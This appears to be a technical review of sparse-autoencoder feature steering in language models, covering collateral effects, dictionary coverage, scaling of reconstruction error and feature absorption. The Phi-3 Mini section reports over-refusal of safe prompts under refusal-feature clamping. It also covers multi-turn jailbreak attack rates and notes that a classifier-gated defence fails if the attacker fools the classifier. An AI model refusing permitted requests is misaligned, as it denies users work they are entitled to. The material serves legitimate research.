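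Suppose d and the gradients of two later features, A and B, are unit vectors. The gradient of A is nearly perpendicular to d, with a cosine of 0.02, and the gradient of B has a cosine of 0.4 with d.

| Strength α | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4 |

If we count a feature as disturbed when it changes by more than 0.05, steering at a strength of 1 disturbs only B, while steering at a strength of 10 disturbs both. So the number of disturbed features can grow with strength even while the approximation holds.

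The gradient depends on h, so the same push can raise a later feature in one text and lower it in another. The approximation also misses many of the effects of strong steering. ReLU's gradient is zero for negative inputs, so the formula predicts no change in an inactive feature at any strength. Suppose the input to B's ReLU is −1. A push of 1 raises it to −0.6, which leaves B inactive, but a push of 10 raises it to 3 and switches B on.

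### Measuring stability and collateral spread

Duan used this approximation to decide which properties of a feature might predict its side effects, then measured the side effects directly. The study covers 300 features in each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It leaves out features that are almost never or almost always active.

For each feature, Duan took 48-token passages from Wikipedia: 16 passages on which the feature was strongly active, 16 on which it was weakly active or inactive, and 16 chosen at random. Duan added the feature's decoder direction once, at the last token, with α = 1, then recorded the changes in the logits (the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities) and in the features of a second SAE at a later layer.

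Stability measures whether the feature affects the output in the same way in every context. If Δᵢ is the change in the logits in context i, and Δ̄ is the average change over all contexts, then

stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

A stability of 1 means that all the changes lie along one line. Because the score uses the absolute value, a feature that raises a word in some contexts and lowers it in others can still score high. Duan also computed a signed version, in which such reversals lower the score.

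Collateral spread is the average number of later features that change by more than 0.05, out of a fixed panel of features that are often active. The main measure divides this by the size of the effect on the output:

collateral per unit of effect = (number of later features changed) / (average length of Δᵢ)

### Which features have side effects?

Duan tried to predict these measurements from statistics that don't require steering. These statistics describe the feature's encoder and decoder weights, how often and how evenly it is active, which features are active alongside it, and its logit footprint. The footprint is how much the logits would change if the decoder direction were passed directly to the output matrix. The main predictor excludes the feature's activation magnitude, which Duan used as a separate baseline.

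The first two columns of numbers are rank correlations between predicted and measured values, for features that played no part in fitting the predictor.

| Model | Stability | Number of later features changed | Strongest single predictor of a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding (0.47 with number changed) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Logit footprint (0.39 with number changed) |
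| Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | 0.38 | Length of encoder weights (0.35 with signed stability) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.63 | Logit footprint (0.46 with number changed) |

In GPT-2, steering features with crowded directions disturbed more later features, as the approximation suggests. But crowding was not the best predictor in every model, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another. Averaged over eight measures, the full set of statistics predicted better than the feature's frequency alone, by 0.19 in Gemma and by 0.39 to 0.45 in the other models.

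Some of the success in Llama probably comes from differences in steering strength. Llama's decoder directions vary in length, so adding a direction once moves the residual stream further for some features than for others. Direction length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the effect on the logits. When Duan controlled for effect size and natural activation, stability remained predictable in Llama (0.29), GPT-2 and Pythia, but not in Gemma.

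### Choosing features in advance

Duan also ran a more practical test of whether the predictions help someone choose features. Duan trained the predictor on some features and ranked the rest by a score that is higher for features with high stability and low collateral. Duan then took a "clean" group from the top of the ranking and a "messy" group from the bottom, with 25 to 32 features in each and similar predicted effect sizes, and steered with both groups on 256 or 512 new passages.

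The table gives the results for the main predictor in each model. In GPT-2, the predictor used only the encoder and decoder weights. Llama appears twice because Duan repeated the experiment with wider SAEs.

| Model | Layers left after steering | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral per unit, clean | Collateral per unit, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 4 | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
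| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32K features | 15 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128K features | 15 | 0.260 | 0.222 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

GPT-2 was the only model in which the clean group did significantly better on both collateral and stability, and its collateral result is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia, only stability improved significantly. In Llama with the narrower SAEs, collateral fell by about a quarter but stability hardly changed. In Gemma, collateral fell by 4%, and the features in the clean group were, if anything, less stable.

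The predictor is therefore a low-compute first filter, and what it selects for depends on the model. It also can't make an unstable set of features stable. In Gemma and Llama, even the clean groups had a stability of only about 0.2.

### Features with no fixed effect

Gemma's features look even less stable on the signed score, which counts reversals against them. That score was 0.07 to 0.10, about half the absolute score or less. On average, the logit changes were nearly perpendicular to the mean change, and some pointed partly against it. In Llama's wider SAE, by contrast, the signed and absolute scores were almost equal.

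Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found similar inconsistency in Gemma-2-2B when they removed active features instead of adding directions. Each intervention was therefore as large as the feature's natural contribution. They worked at layer 12, as Duan did, but used three other types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. In all three, few features changed the logits in a consistent direction across contexts.

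They suggest that this is partly because features have different functions. Some carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city belongs to, while others support an operation on whatever the context supplies. In one of their tasks, the prompt contains a sequence of random words and later repeats part of it, and the model has to produce the word that followed in the original sequence. A feature that helps with this copying must favour a different word in each prompt.

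The effects of such features mostly followed no simple pattern. The features for factual information had more orderly effects, though these usually spread over several directions. A feature with low stability can therefore still be useful to the model, but nobody can rely on it to produce the same change everywhere, which steering with a single feature requires.

### Why the four models don't show a trend with size

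Stability was lowest in the two larger models, and collateral per unit of effect was lowest in the largest. This comparison can't show that features become less consistent but better contained as models grow.

Stability correlates with the number of layers after the steered one at least as well as it does with model size. Duan steered Pythia with only one layer left, so the direction could interact little with the context before reaching the output. Gemma had 13 layers left and Llama had 15. Steering these larger models near their last layer might have made their features look much more stable.

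The same nominal strength was also a much larger relative change in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-2B, because Gemma's residual vectors are far longer. If the averages that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured also hold at Duan's layers, a direction of length one is about 0.1% of the residual vector's length in Gemma and 3% in Llama. A change as small as Gemma's could even be lost to rounding error if the model ran at reduced numerical precision, which would lower its stability for reasons unrelated to its features.

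In both models, Duan's additions were far weaker than those used in ordinary steering. Louapre, for example, had to add 8.5 times the direction to make Llama talk about the Eiffel Tower. Duan's additions barely changed the next-token probabilities, so the study tests small additions, where a first-order approximation should work best.

Collateral change per unit of effect is even harder to compare between models. The clean features changed about 12 later features in GPT-2 and 15 in Gemma. Gemma's ratio of later features changed to logit change is eight times better only because its logits changed by nearly ten times as much. Part of that difference comes from Gemma's vocabulary, which is about five times as large. Even if every logit changed by the same amount in both models, the vector of logit changes would have a larger norm in Gemma because it has more entries.

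Llama's low score reflects fewer disturbed features, roughly three or four out of a panel of 1,024. But Duan gives the panel's size only for Llama, and the threshold of 0.05 isn't adjusted for how large activations usually are in each SAE. The type of SAE also varies, with ReLU for GPT-2 and Pythia, JumpReLU for Gemma, and TopK for Llama.

Dividing collateral by the effect doesn't remove the influence of steering strength either. When Duan raised α from 0.5 to 1 in GPT-2, collateral per unit of effect rose from 0.76 to 1.71 for the clean features, presumably because many small changes crossed the threshold. (The 1.71 should match the 3.49 in the main results, which used the same strength. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.) At α = 2, the clean group no longer had significantly less collateral than the messy one, although it was still more stable. A screening result at one strength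 may therefore not hold at another.

### Llama with a wider dictionary

The two versions of the Llama experiment are a better controlled comparison. They use the same model, layers, passages and steering strength, but dictionary width rises from about 32,000 to 128,000 features.

The statistics also predicted side effects in the wider dictionary. Their advantage over frequency alone fell only from 0.45 to 0.42, while their advantage over activation magnitude fell from 0.39 to 0.27. The screening results were weaker, and neither of the main predictor's differences was statistically significant. A predictor based only on logit footprints found more stable features in the wider dictionary (0.258 against 0.210), but not features with less collateral.

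Duan concludes that the benefit of screening is less stable in the wider dictionary. That may be right, but the evidence is weak, because with 25 features per group a difference can easily gain or lose statistical significance. The main predictor's clean group still had 15% less collateral than its messy group, compared with 26% before, and the gap in stability grew.

With the wider dictionary, stability was slightly higher in most of the groups, but so was collateral, so the results don't show that its features were cleaner overall. Duan also replaced the later SAE used to measure collateral with a wider one, which changed the panel of features. If wider dictionaries split features into narrower ones, one disturbance might be counted several times in the new panel.

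### Lost ability in Phi-3 Mini

Counting disturbed features gives little idea of what a user would notice. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* measures side effects on the model's abilities instead. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and kept the error term when steering.

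To find a refusal feature, they asked the model for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each one at 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts. They then compared steering with this feature to using a system prompt that told the model to act responsibly and refuse attempts to bypass its safety instructions.

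| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
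| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The clamp made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, as intended, but the model also refused many safe ones and became less accurate on every test of ability. With the feature clamped at 12, the model's MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The system prompt led the model to refuse fewer single unsafe prompts than the clamp did, but it worked slightly better against attacks spread over a conversation and reduced ability almost not at all.

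The steered model scored lower because it gave more wrong answers. The team found no refusals in its answers to these tests, so over-refusal doesn't explain the drop. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than the other options. The SAE's reconstruction doesn't explain the lower scores either, because running the model on the reconstruction without steering lowered its MMLU score by about two points and slightly raised the other two scores.

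O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy to test whether refusal is a special case, since a cautious model could become less willing to commit to an answer. Accuracy fell by similar or larger amounts, and in one answer the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Clamping the philosophy feature also affected refusals. On the 250-prompt sample, the model refused 34% of unsafe prompts, down from 58%, but 30% of safe ones, up from 6%.

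### Strength, choice of feature and model

O'Brien and colleagues don't explain how the clamp damages the model's abilities, but their other results show that much of the damage comes from high strengths. When they clamped two refusal features together at 4, the success rate of one kind of automated attack fell from 54% to 13%, while the model's MMLU score fell by only three points and its GSM8K score rose by two. With both features at 12, its GSM8K score fell to 8%. The attack works by suppressing refusal, though, so a weak clamp may be unusually effective against it.

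The side effects also depend on which feature is steered. Steering the second refusal feature alone, at a strength of 12, raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 79% and lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 77%. The team had chosen the first feature because it strongly affected refusals, which may have favoured a feature with strong effects on everything else.

The experiment was repeated on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models are most comparable at settings that raised refusals of unsafe prompts by about 20 points.

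| Change in percentage points | Phi-3 Mini, second feature at 12 | Llama-3.1-8B, feature 28305 at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | +21 | +20 |
| Safe prompts refused | +13 | +9 |
| MMLU | −11 | −9 |
| GSM8K | −6 | −18 |

The larger model has no clear advantage here. Its GSM8K score was also very sensitive to steering strength, dropping from 61% to 7% when the clamp increased from 2.5 to 3. The comparison uses single features from separately trained SAEs, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size in general.

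As one remedy, the team tested clamping the feature only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe. This kept about three quarters of the gain in refusals on Phi-3 Mini and avoided most of the damage. However, it doesn't make the feature more precise, and an attacker who fools the classifier also avoids the steering.

Duan cites the results on Phi-3 Mini as a direct reason to measure collateral effects. Nobody has shown that steering the features that Duan's method predicts to be clean would preserve scores on tests like these, and Duan leaves this to future work. Assogba and colleagues' later jailbreak defence often needed many features rather than one.

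### Aiming at one feature

Chalnev and colleagues tried to reduce side effects by changing the steering vector. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, searches for a direction that makes the model write text on which the chosen feature is active, because the feature's decoder direction may not be the best way to produce its concept.

They first measured what many different vectors do to Gemma-2-2B:

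1. Take a steering vector and choose its strength so that the model's prediction loss rises by 0.5.
2. Let the steered model write short texts.
3. Run these texts through the unsteered model and its SAE, and average the activation of every feature.
4. Subtract the averages for texts written without steering.

The result is a list y of changes in 16,384 features. The team repeated this for 50,000 vectors, which they took from the decoder of a wider SAE at the same layer, and fitted a linear formula that predicts y from a steering vector x of length one:

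y ≈ xM + b

Column Mⱼ of the matrix M is the direction that should raise feature j most. The list b contains changes that occur with steering in general, whatever the direction. The final steering vector combines the two, then gets rescaled to length one:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The formula has no explicit penalty for disturbing other features, but Chalnev and colleagues argue that the choice of strength in step 1 penalizes this indirectly. A direction that disturbs many features reaches the limit on loss at a low strength, so it shows only a small effect on feature j and contributes little to Mⱼ. They also tried solving the equation for a vector that would change only feature j, but it scored only a third as well on average.

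The tests of the method covered nine topics, including weddings, London and anger. The steered model continued the words "I think" for 32 tokens, and GPT-4o mini rated how well each text fit the topic and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the best steering strength for each topic.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.129 | 0.218 |
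| Dense steering vector | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.338 |

On the smaller model, the method beat both alternatives on seven topics. The difference is clearest for the London feature, where the targeted vector scored 0.538 and the feature's own decoder direction scored 0.006.

On the larger model, the targeted vectors beat the dense ones on only four topics. The SAE used to measure effects had about 16,000 features for both models, but layer 12 is proportionally much earlier in the larger one. The larger model's SAE also had no feature specifically for London, so the team combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. The better score for plain SAE features on the larger model is therefore only weak evidence that they become easier to steer with as models grow.

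The evidence that the method reduces side effects is also weaker than the evidence that it produces the topic. Subtracting the general effects of steering led the judge to rate the text as more coherent than unsteered text, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, which may have skewed the ratings. At strengths well above the best one, the London vector produced text about little except fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

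O'Brien and colleagues mention the method as a way to combine dense vectors with SAE features, but they steered with the features directly. Chalnev and colleagues tested only base models on short continuations and did not test knowledge or mathematics. It is unknown whether a targeted refusal vector would have preserved Phi-3 Mini's abilities.

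## How many features does a larger model need?

The SAE that Chalnev and colleagues used on Gemma-2-9B had no feature specifically for London. Output scores and side-effect predictions can't help with a concept that has no feature. Whether a concept has a feature depends mostly on how common the concept is and how many of the dictionary's features are in use.

### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested whether their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet had features for particular concepts, so dictionary width varied while model size stayed the same. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that activated most strongly on its last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature based on texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation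 that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists didn't count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just passed.

Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the widest had large gaps. Claude could list all of the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. That figure could be too low, because a borough's feature might have ranked sixth on the phrase, or too high, because the lenient rule on explanations accepts features that cover more than one place. The team also did not report steering with any of the borough features, so the share of boroughs one could steer towards may be lower.

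A model can also represent a concept with several features at once. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Someone could try turning up both, but each would probably also bring in places that fit only half of the description.

### The frequency rule

The concepts that had their own features were mostly common ones. The team looked up 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts are rough, since a search for the metal "lead" also finds the verb.

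In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

A live feature is one that was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The rest are dead.

| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

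With 12 million live features, the threshold is about one mention per 12 million tokens. The chance of finding a feature rises gradually with frequency, so this isn't a sharp cutoff. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer than that threshold and would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

An SAE stores an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each feature. For Gemma-2-9B, whose residual vectors have 3,584 entries, a billion features would therefore take about 7 trillion weights, roughly 800 times as many as the model itself has. If 65% of the features died, as in the widest Claude SAE, the dictionary would have to be nearly three times as large to leave a billion working features.

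Templeton and colleagues tentatively connect the rule with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common one. If an SAE learns concepts in order of frequency, a dictionary with N live features covers the N most common concepts, and the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes, Chris Olah, a co-author of the Claude paper, roughly estimates how many features the SAEs missed. The widest SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumes at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He thinks features below some frequency may remain practically impossible to find.

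The rule contains no term for model size, and the team tested it on only one model. A larger model presumably encodes more rare facts, so a dictionary of fixed width would cover a smaller share of what it encodes. This matters less for steering than it sounds, because people mostly want to steer common things such as tone, honesty or refusal. It matters more to someone who wants to suppress a model's information about one obscure chemical.

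Rare features are also hard to check. To measure how reliably features respond to their concepts, Anthropic had Claude search 160,000 snippets, or about 20 million tokens, for texts on the four concepts in its specificity test. Claude found too few about the Golden Gate Bridge for this measurement. A concept at the threshold of the widest SAE would appear only about twice in that much text.

### Dead features

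The widest Claude SAE has 32 times as many features as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Many of its dead features were avoidable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features, trained at OpenAI on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Only 7% of its features were dead by the same definition, so it had more live features than the widest Claude SAE, which is twice as wide.

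"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reports that up to 90% of features died, meaning they stopped activating, when nothing was done to prevent it. Two remedies were especially important. The first is to start each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction. The second is an extra training loss that uses dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss, which gives the dead features a training signal.

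Some features counted as dead may only be rare. Suppose a feature is active only on mentions of a concept, which occur on average once every 12 million tokens. If the mentions are scattered at random, more than 40% of 10-million-token samples will contain none, and the feature will be counted as dead in those samples.

Later work has made dead features look even more avoidable, at least in small dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports almost none in SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with no added overhead, by constraining training so that features keep activating. Its dictionaries had about 4,000 and 65,000 features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares language models with models of images, proteins and genomes. With the same SAE design, the share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%, and in the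 worst cases some vector entries were large and nearly constant on every token. Every language model in the comparison had at least one setting that left no dead features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still lists dead features as a persistent challenge.

Reviving dead features would improve coverage only modestly. If only 7% of the widest Claude SAE's features had been dead, it would have had about 31 million live ones, and the threshold would have moved from one mention in 12 million tokens to one in 31 million, which is still too high to cover Olah's coffee shops.

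Features that need fewer weights would help more. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) saves weights by restricting each decoder direction to a fixed subset of the vector's entries. However, its main test is on Pythia-70M, whose vectors have only 512 entries, so it provides little evidence about dictionaries with a billion features.

### How error falls with width

Researchers can't list every concept a model has, so most work on scaling measures reconstruction error instead. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors. With n features in the dictionary and k of them active on each token,

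error = A·n^(−a) + B

The three constants depend on k:

- a = 0.017 + 0.042·ln k
- A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k)
- B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k)

Always predicting the average activation would give an error of 1, so an error of 0.3 means the SAE explains 70% of the variance. For k = 32, the formula gives a = 0.163, A = 1.49 and B = 0.20. The table applies it to a few widths. The row for a billion features extrapolates far beyond any SAE the team trained.

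| Features in the SAE | Error, 32 active | Error, 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Adding features to the dictionary is an inefficient way to reduce error. At 1 million features, letting four times as many be active on each token helps more than making the dictionary 16 times as large. But in the team's tests on GPT-2-small, simple word patterns explained features less well when more features were active per token.

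The bottom row is the part of the error that, according to the formula, doesn't come from having too few features. It can't be a strict limit because, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature, by having a direction for each possible vector. Such an SAE would be useless for interpretation, so falling error doesn't prove that the features are better.

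In more direct tests of the features on GPT-2-small, wider dictionaries were generally better at including a feature for each of 61 known properties, such as the language of a text, and removing one of their features tended to affect fewer output tokens. The team says that many randomly chosen feature activations in GPT-4 still didn't fit a single clear meaning, but hopes that better methods and more scale will fix this.

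Wider dictionaries also need more training text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Templeton and colleagues expect it to grow in proportion to n, because an SAE probably needs a certain number of examples of each concept. Starting from 40 billion tokens for 16 million features, a billion features would take about 0.6 trillion tokens by the first rule and 2.5 trillion by the second. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the slower growth can't continue forever, since each feature would eventually have almost no training examples.

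### The effect of model size

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, always at the same relative depth and with 32 active features per token. Larger models needed more features to reach the same error. Their exponent was also worse, so each doubling of the dictionary removed a smaller fraction of the error.

This is the most direct evidence that a larger model needs a wider dictionary, but OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the models, so it doesn't give a usable ratio of features to parameters. Keeping k constant may also have put the larger models at a disadvantage. If a larger model represents more concepts on each token, 32 features will leave out more of them however wide the dictionary is. The result also concerns reconstruction, not steering. A feature for a common concept could steer both models equally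 well even if the larger model's dictionary missed more rare concepts.

The formula for GPT-4 comes from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) checked whether its form holds elsewhere by fitting a simpler version, without the constant B, to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs on every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The exponent varied a lot with depth. At 50 active features per token, it was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181 at the same relative depth, but lower in the middle and final layers.

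An exponent of 0.181 means that doubling the dictionary removes about 12% of the reducible error. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling would remove only 7%. The Claude SAEs and many of the Gemma SAEs used in steering experiments come from middle layers, where extra width seems to help less than the GPT-4 formula implies. But the Gemma SAEs did not all have the same training budget, so some of the variation could come from how Google trained them.

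### Curved families of features

Zaher and colleagues explain the differences between layers by the shape of the activations. Sums of a few straight directions approximate flat shapes better than curved ones. A measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 9-billion-parameter model. Curvature also changes with depth, but it predicted the exponents of layers left out of the fit better than depth alone did.

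In real layers, curvature tends to rise with the number of dimensions along which activations vary locally. To separate their effects, the team also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes in which the two varied independently. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly error fell as the SAE got wider, while curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width, 4,096 features. SAEs reconstructed completely flat shapes almost perfectly. It is still unknown whether an SAE trained on a real model would have some error even at unlimited width.

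Curvature might also reduce the number of concepts a dictionary covers. Some concepts, such as the time of day, vary continuously and may form a loop rather than a set of separate directions. An SAE can represent a loop with two or three dozen features, each of which is active on a short arc and reduces the loss a little. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask when an SAE would lower its loss more by using features this way than by using them for rarer concepts.

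Their model assumes that the ith most common concept has frequency pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving it nᵢ features reduces its loss to nᵢ^−β. The total loss is then

p₁·n₁^−β + p₂·n₂^−β + p₃·n₃^−β + …

In the best allocation, an extra feature helps equally whichever concept it is assigned to. This makes nᵢ proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β). If β is larger than α, extra features for a common concept quickly stop being useful, and the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. If β is smaller, the most common concepts keep a fixed share of all the features, and the number of concepts covered grows only as the width to the power 1/γ. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide covers only five times as many concepts.

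A single curved concept can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, the most common concept was curved and all the others were ordinary on-or-off features. A dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts, because nearly all the remaining features represented parts of the curved one.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, but most of their evidence suggests they don't. In their toy experiments, SAEs behaved this way when every point on the curve had the same strength. When the strength varied, as it does in real activations, extra features stopped helping after about two per dimension. In Gemma-2-2B, they also found few of the nearly identical decoder directions expected if many features covered one curve.

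Their estimate of α from real SAEs is less convincing. They ranked the features of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each was active and found that frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74. They took this to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the power is −(1+α), so these values seem to imply a negative α, which would put the SAEs in the harmless case.

### What the unexplained part means for steering

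The Claude SAEs failed to reconstruct up to 35% of the variance in the activations. Because variance is proportional to the square of length, an error of that size is about 59% as long as the activation vector, measured from the average activation. This is similar in size to the vectors added to steer Llama and Gemma in earlier experiments. The error is therefore a large part of what later layers receive, and clamping does not change it if the experimenter adds it back.

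Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a linear formula to predict the error vector from the original activation. It typically captured about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. If the error were only random noise, the formula should have captured almost nothing. They suspect that the predictable part includes concepts the SAE has not yet learned.

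In the middle layers of both Gemma models, wider SAEs had less of this predictable error, but the rest of the error stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. New SAEs trained on the remaining error reconstructed it badly, and their features were harder to interpret. Wider SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones, so extra width may not help with a concept that occurs mainly in badly reconstructed contexts.

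The SAE's reconstruction error matters much more for suppressing a concept than for introducing one. Suppose the model represents a concept with 10 units along some direction, and the SAE has a feature with exactly that direction but an activation of only 7, which leaves the other 3 units in the error. Clamping the feature to zero removes 7 units, but later layers can still use the remaining 3. Clamping it to 70 brings the total to 73, and the 3 units make no practical difference. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, all 10 units are in the error or spread over other features, so there is no single feature to clamp.

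This may partly explain why Goodfire often had to turn down several features to prevent a behaviour that one feature could produce. A negative clamp, −3 in this example, can remove what is left, but the right value changes from token to token. Engels and colleagues measured the error as a whole, so their results don't show how much of any particular concept typically remains.

Discarding the error would remove any hidden copy of the concept, but it would also make the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature SAE, its prediction loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common scale, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction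 scores well on this scale.

Dense steering vectors avoid some of this difficulty. They come from the full activations, including the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct, so they can capture a concept that no feature in the dictionary represents.

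## Does feature splitting make steering narrower or weaker?

A wider dictionary covers rarer concepts, but it also changes the features for common ones. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different widths on Claude 3 Sonnet. The narrowest, with about 1 million features, had a feature for San Francisco. The 4-million-feature SAE had two features in its place, and the 34-million-feature SAE had eleven. The new features had directions close to the original's but represented more specific concepts. Because all three SAEs were trained on the same model, this is an effect of dictionary width.

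Some new features in wider SAEs reflect better coverage rather than splitting. The two wider SAEs also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the narrowest one.

Splitting can help someone who wants a narrow effect. In the widest SAE, the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included separate features for Alcatraz and the Presidio. The narrowest SAE had a feature for popular tourist attractions that was active on the bridge but also on the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Steering with that feature would probably not have made the model focus on the bridge alone. But someone who wants the model to talk about San Francisco in general has to choose among eleven features, and perhaps none of them covers the whole city. We can't tell from this example which effect matters more, because it doesn't include a steering test of the same concept at two widths.

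### Features with holes

A split does little harm if the narrower features together still cover the old concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give an example from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features. One feature is active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants all words beginning with L can find both features and use them together.

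They also found a less obvious kind of split, which they call feature absorption. A general feature remains in the dictionary and seems intact, but it fails to activate in some cases where a narrower feature activates instead.

Their experiments used the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each classifier.

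In layer 3, one feature seemed to represent "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81 and was active on most words beginning with S, but on "short", a feature for that specific word was active instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the logit for S fell by more than 6 relative to the average logit for the wrong letters. Removing any other feature changed this difference by less than 0.5.

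The "short" feature evidently carried information about the letter as well as the word. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the general feature was on other S words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. After the team removed that component from the feature's direction, deleting the feature no longer significantly affected the answer.

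Such holes make the general feature worse at detecting the concept, but they matter less for amplifying it, because additive steering uses the feature's decoder direction and ignores its activations. They do the most harm when the feature is clamped to zero. On "short", its activation is already zero, so the clamp subtracts nothing and the model still represents the letter.

### Why training produces absorption

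Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy dataset with four perpendicular directions. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. They then made direction 1 occur only together with direction 0, as "short" occurs only together with "starts with S". The SAE learned to turn off its feature for direction 0 whenever direction 1 was present, and the decoder direction of its feature for direction 1 became the sum of directions 0 and 1.

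They also proved that this lowers the training loss. Let p be the parent direction and u the extra direction that marks the child, both of length one and perpendicular. A number δ between 0 and 1 says how much of the parent the child's feature absorbs:

- The parent's feature has encoder weights p − δu and decoder direction p.
- The child's feature has encoder weights u and decoder direction u + δp.

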